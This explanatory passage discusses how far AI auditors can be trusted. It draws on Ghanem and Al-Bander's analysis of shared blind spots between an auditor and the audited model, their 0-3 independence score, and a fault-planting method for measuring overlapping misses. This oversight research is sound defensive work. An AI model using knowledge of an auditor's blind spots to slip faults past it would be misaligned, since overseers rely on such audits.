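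Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Those judges were rating text, so the result may not carry over to audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit team using the same model family as the system would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on their assumption that 90% of the auditor's misses have the same cause as the system's, a share nobody has measured.

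An AI auditor that shares a blind spot with the model it audits resembles an auditor biased by familiarity, because it fails to question something it should. But human familiarity takes time to develop, whereas two copies of a model have the same weaknesses from the start. Cooling-off periods and fee limits don't remove those weaknesses, and rotation helps only if the replacement uses a different model. In DeAngelo's terms, the shared blind spot impairs detection, whereas familiarity may also lead a human auditor to keep quiet about a fault they have noticed.

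Self-interest can still lead an assessor to choose the wrong auditor, even if a regulator appoints the assessor. An assessor that gets free use of a company's models saves money by using them to check that company's systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander score an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and how easily someone could have altered the evidence. The lowest score is the overall grade. A regulator's auditor would score 0 if it ran the company's model on the system's own account of its actions.

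For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend fixed programs that do not learn, such as one that compares every payment with an invoice. A person can also repeat the check. Both may still miss the same faults as the AI, since some faults are hard for any checker to spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

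Before relying on an AI auditor, an assessor can measure how much its misses overlap with those of the system it audits. The assessor could plant 1,000 known faults, have the system and the auditor search for them separately, and count how many both miss. If each misses 100, about 10 shared misses would suggest that their misses are independent, while about 55 would mean that the auditor catches fewer than half of the faults the system misses.
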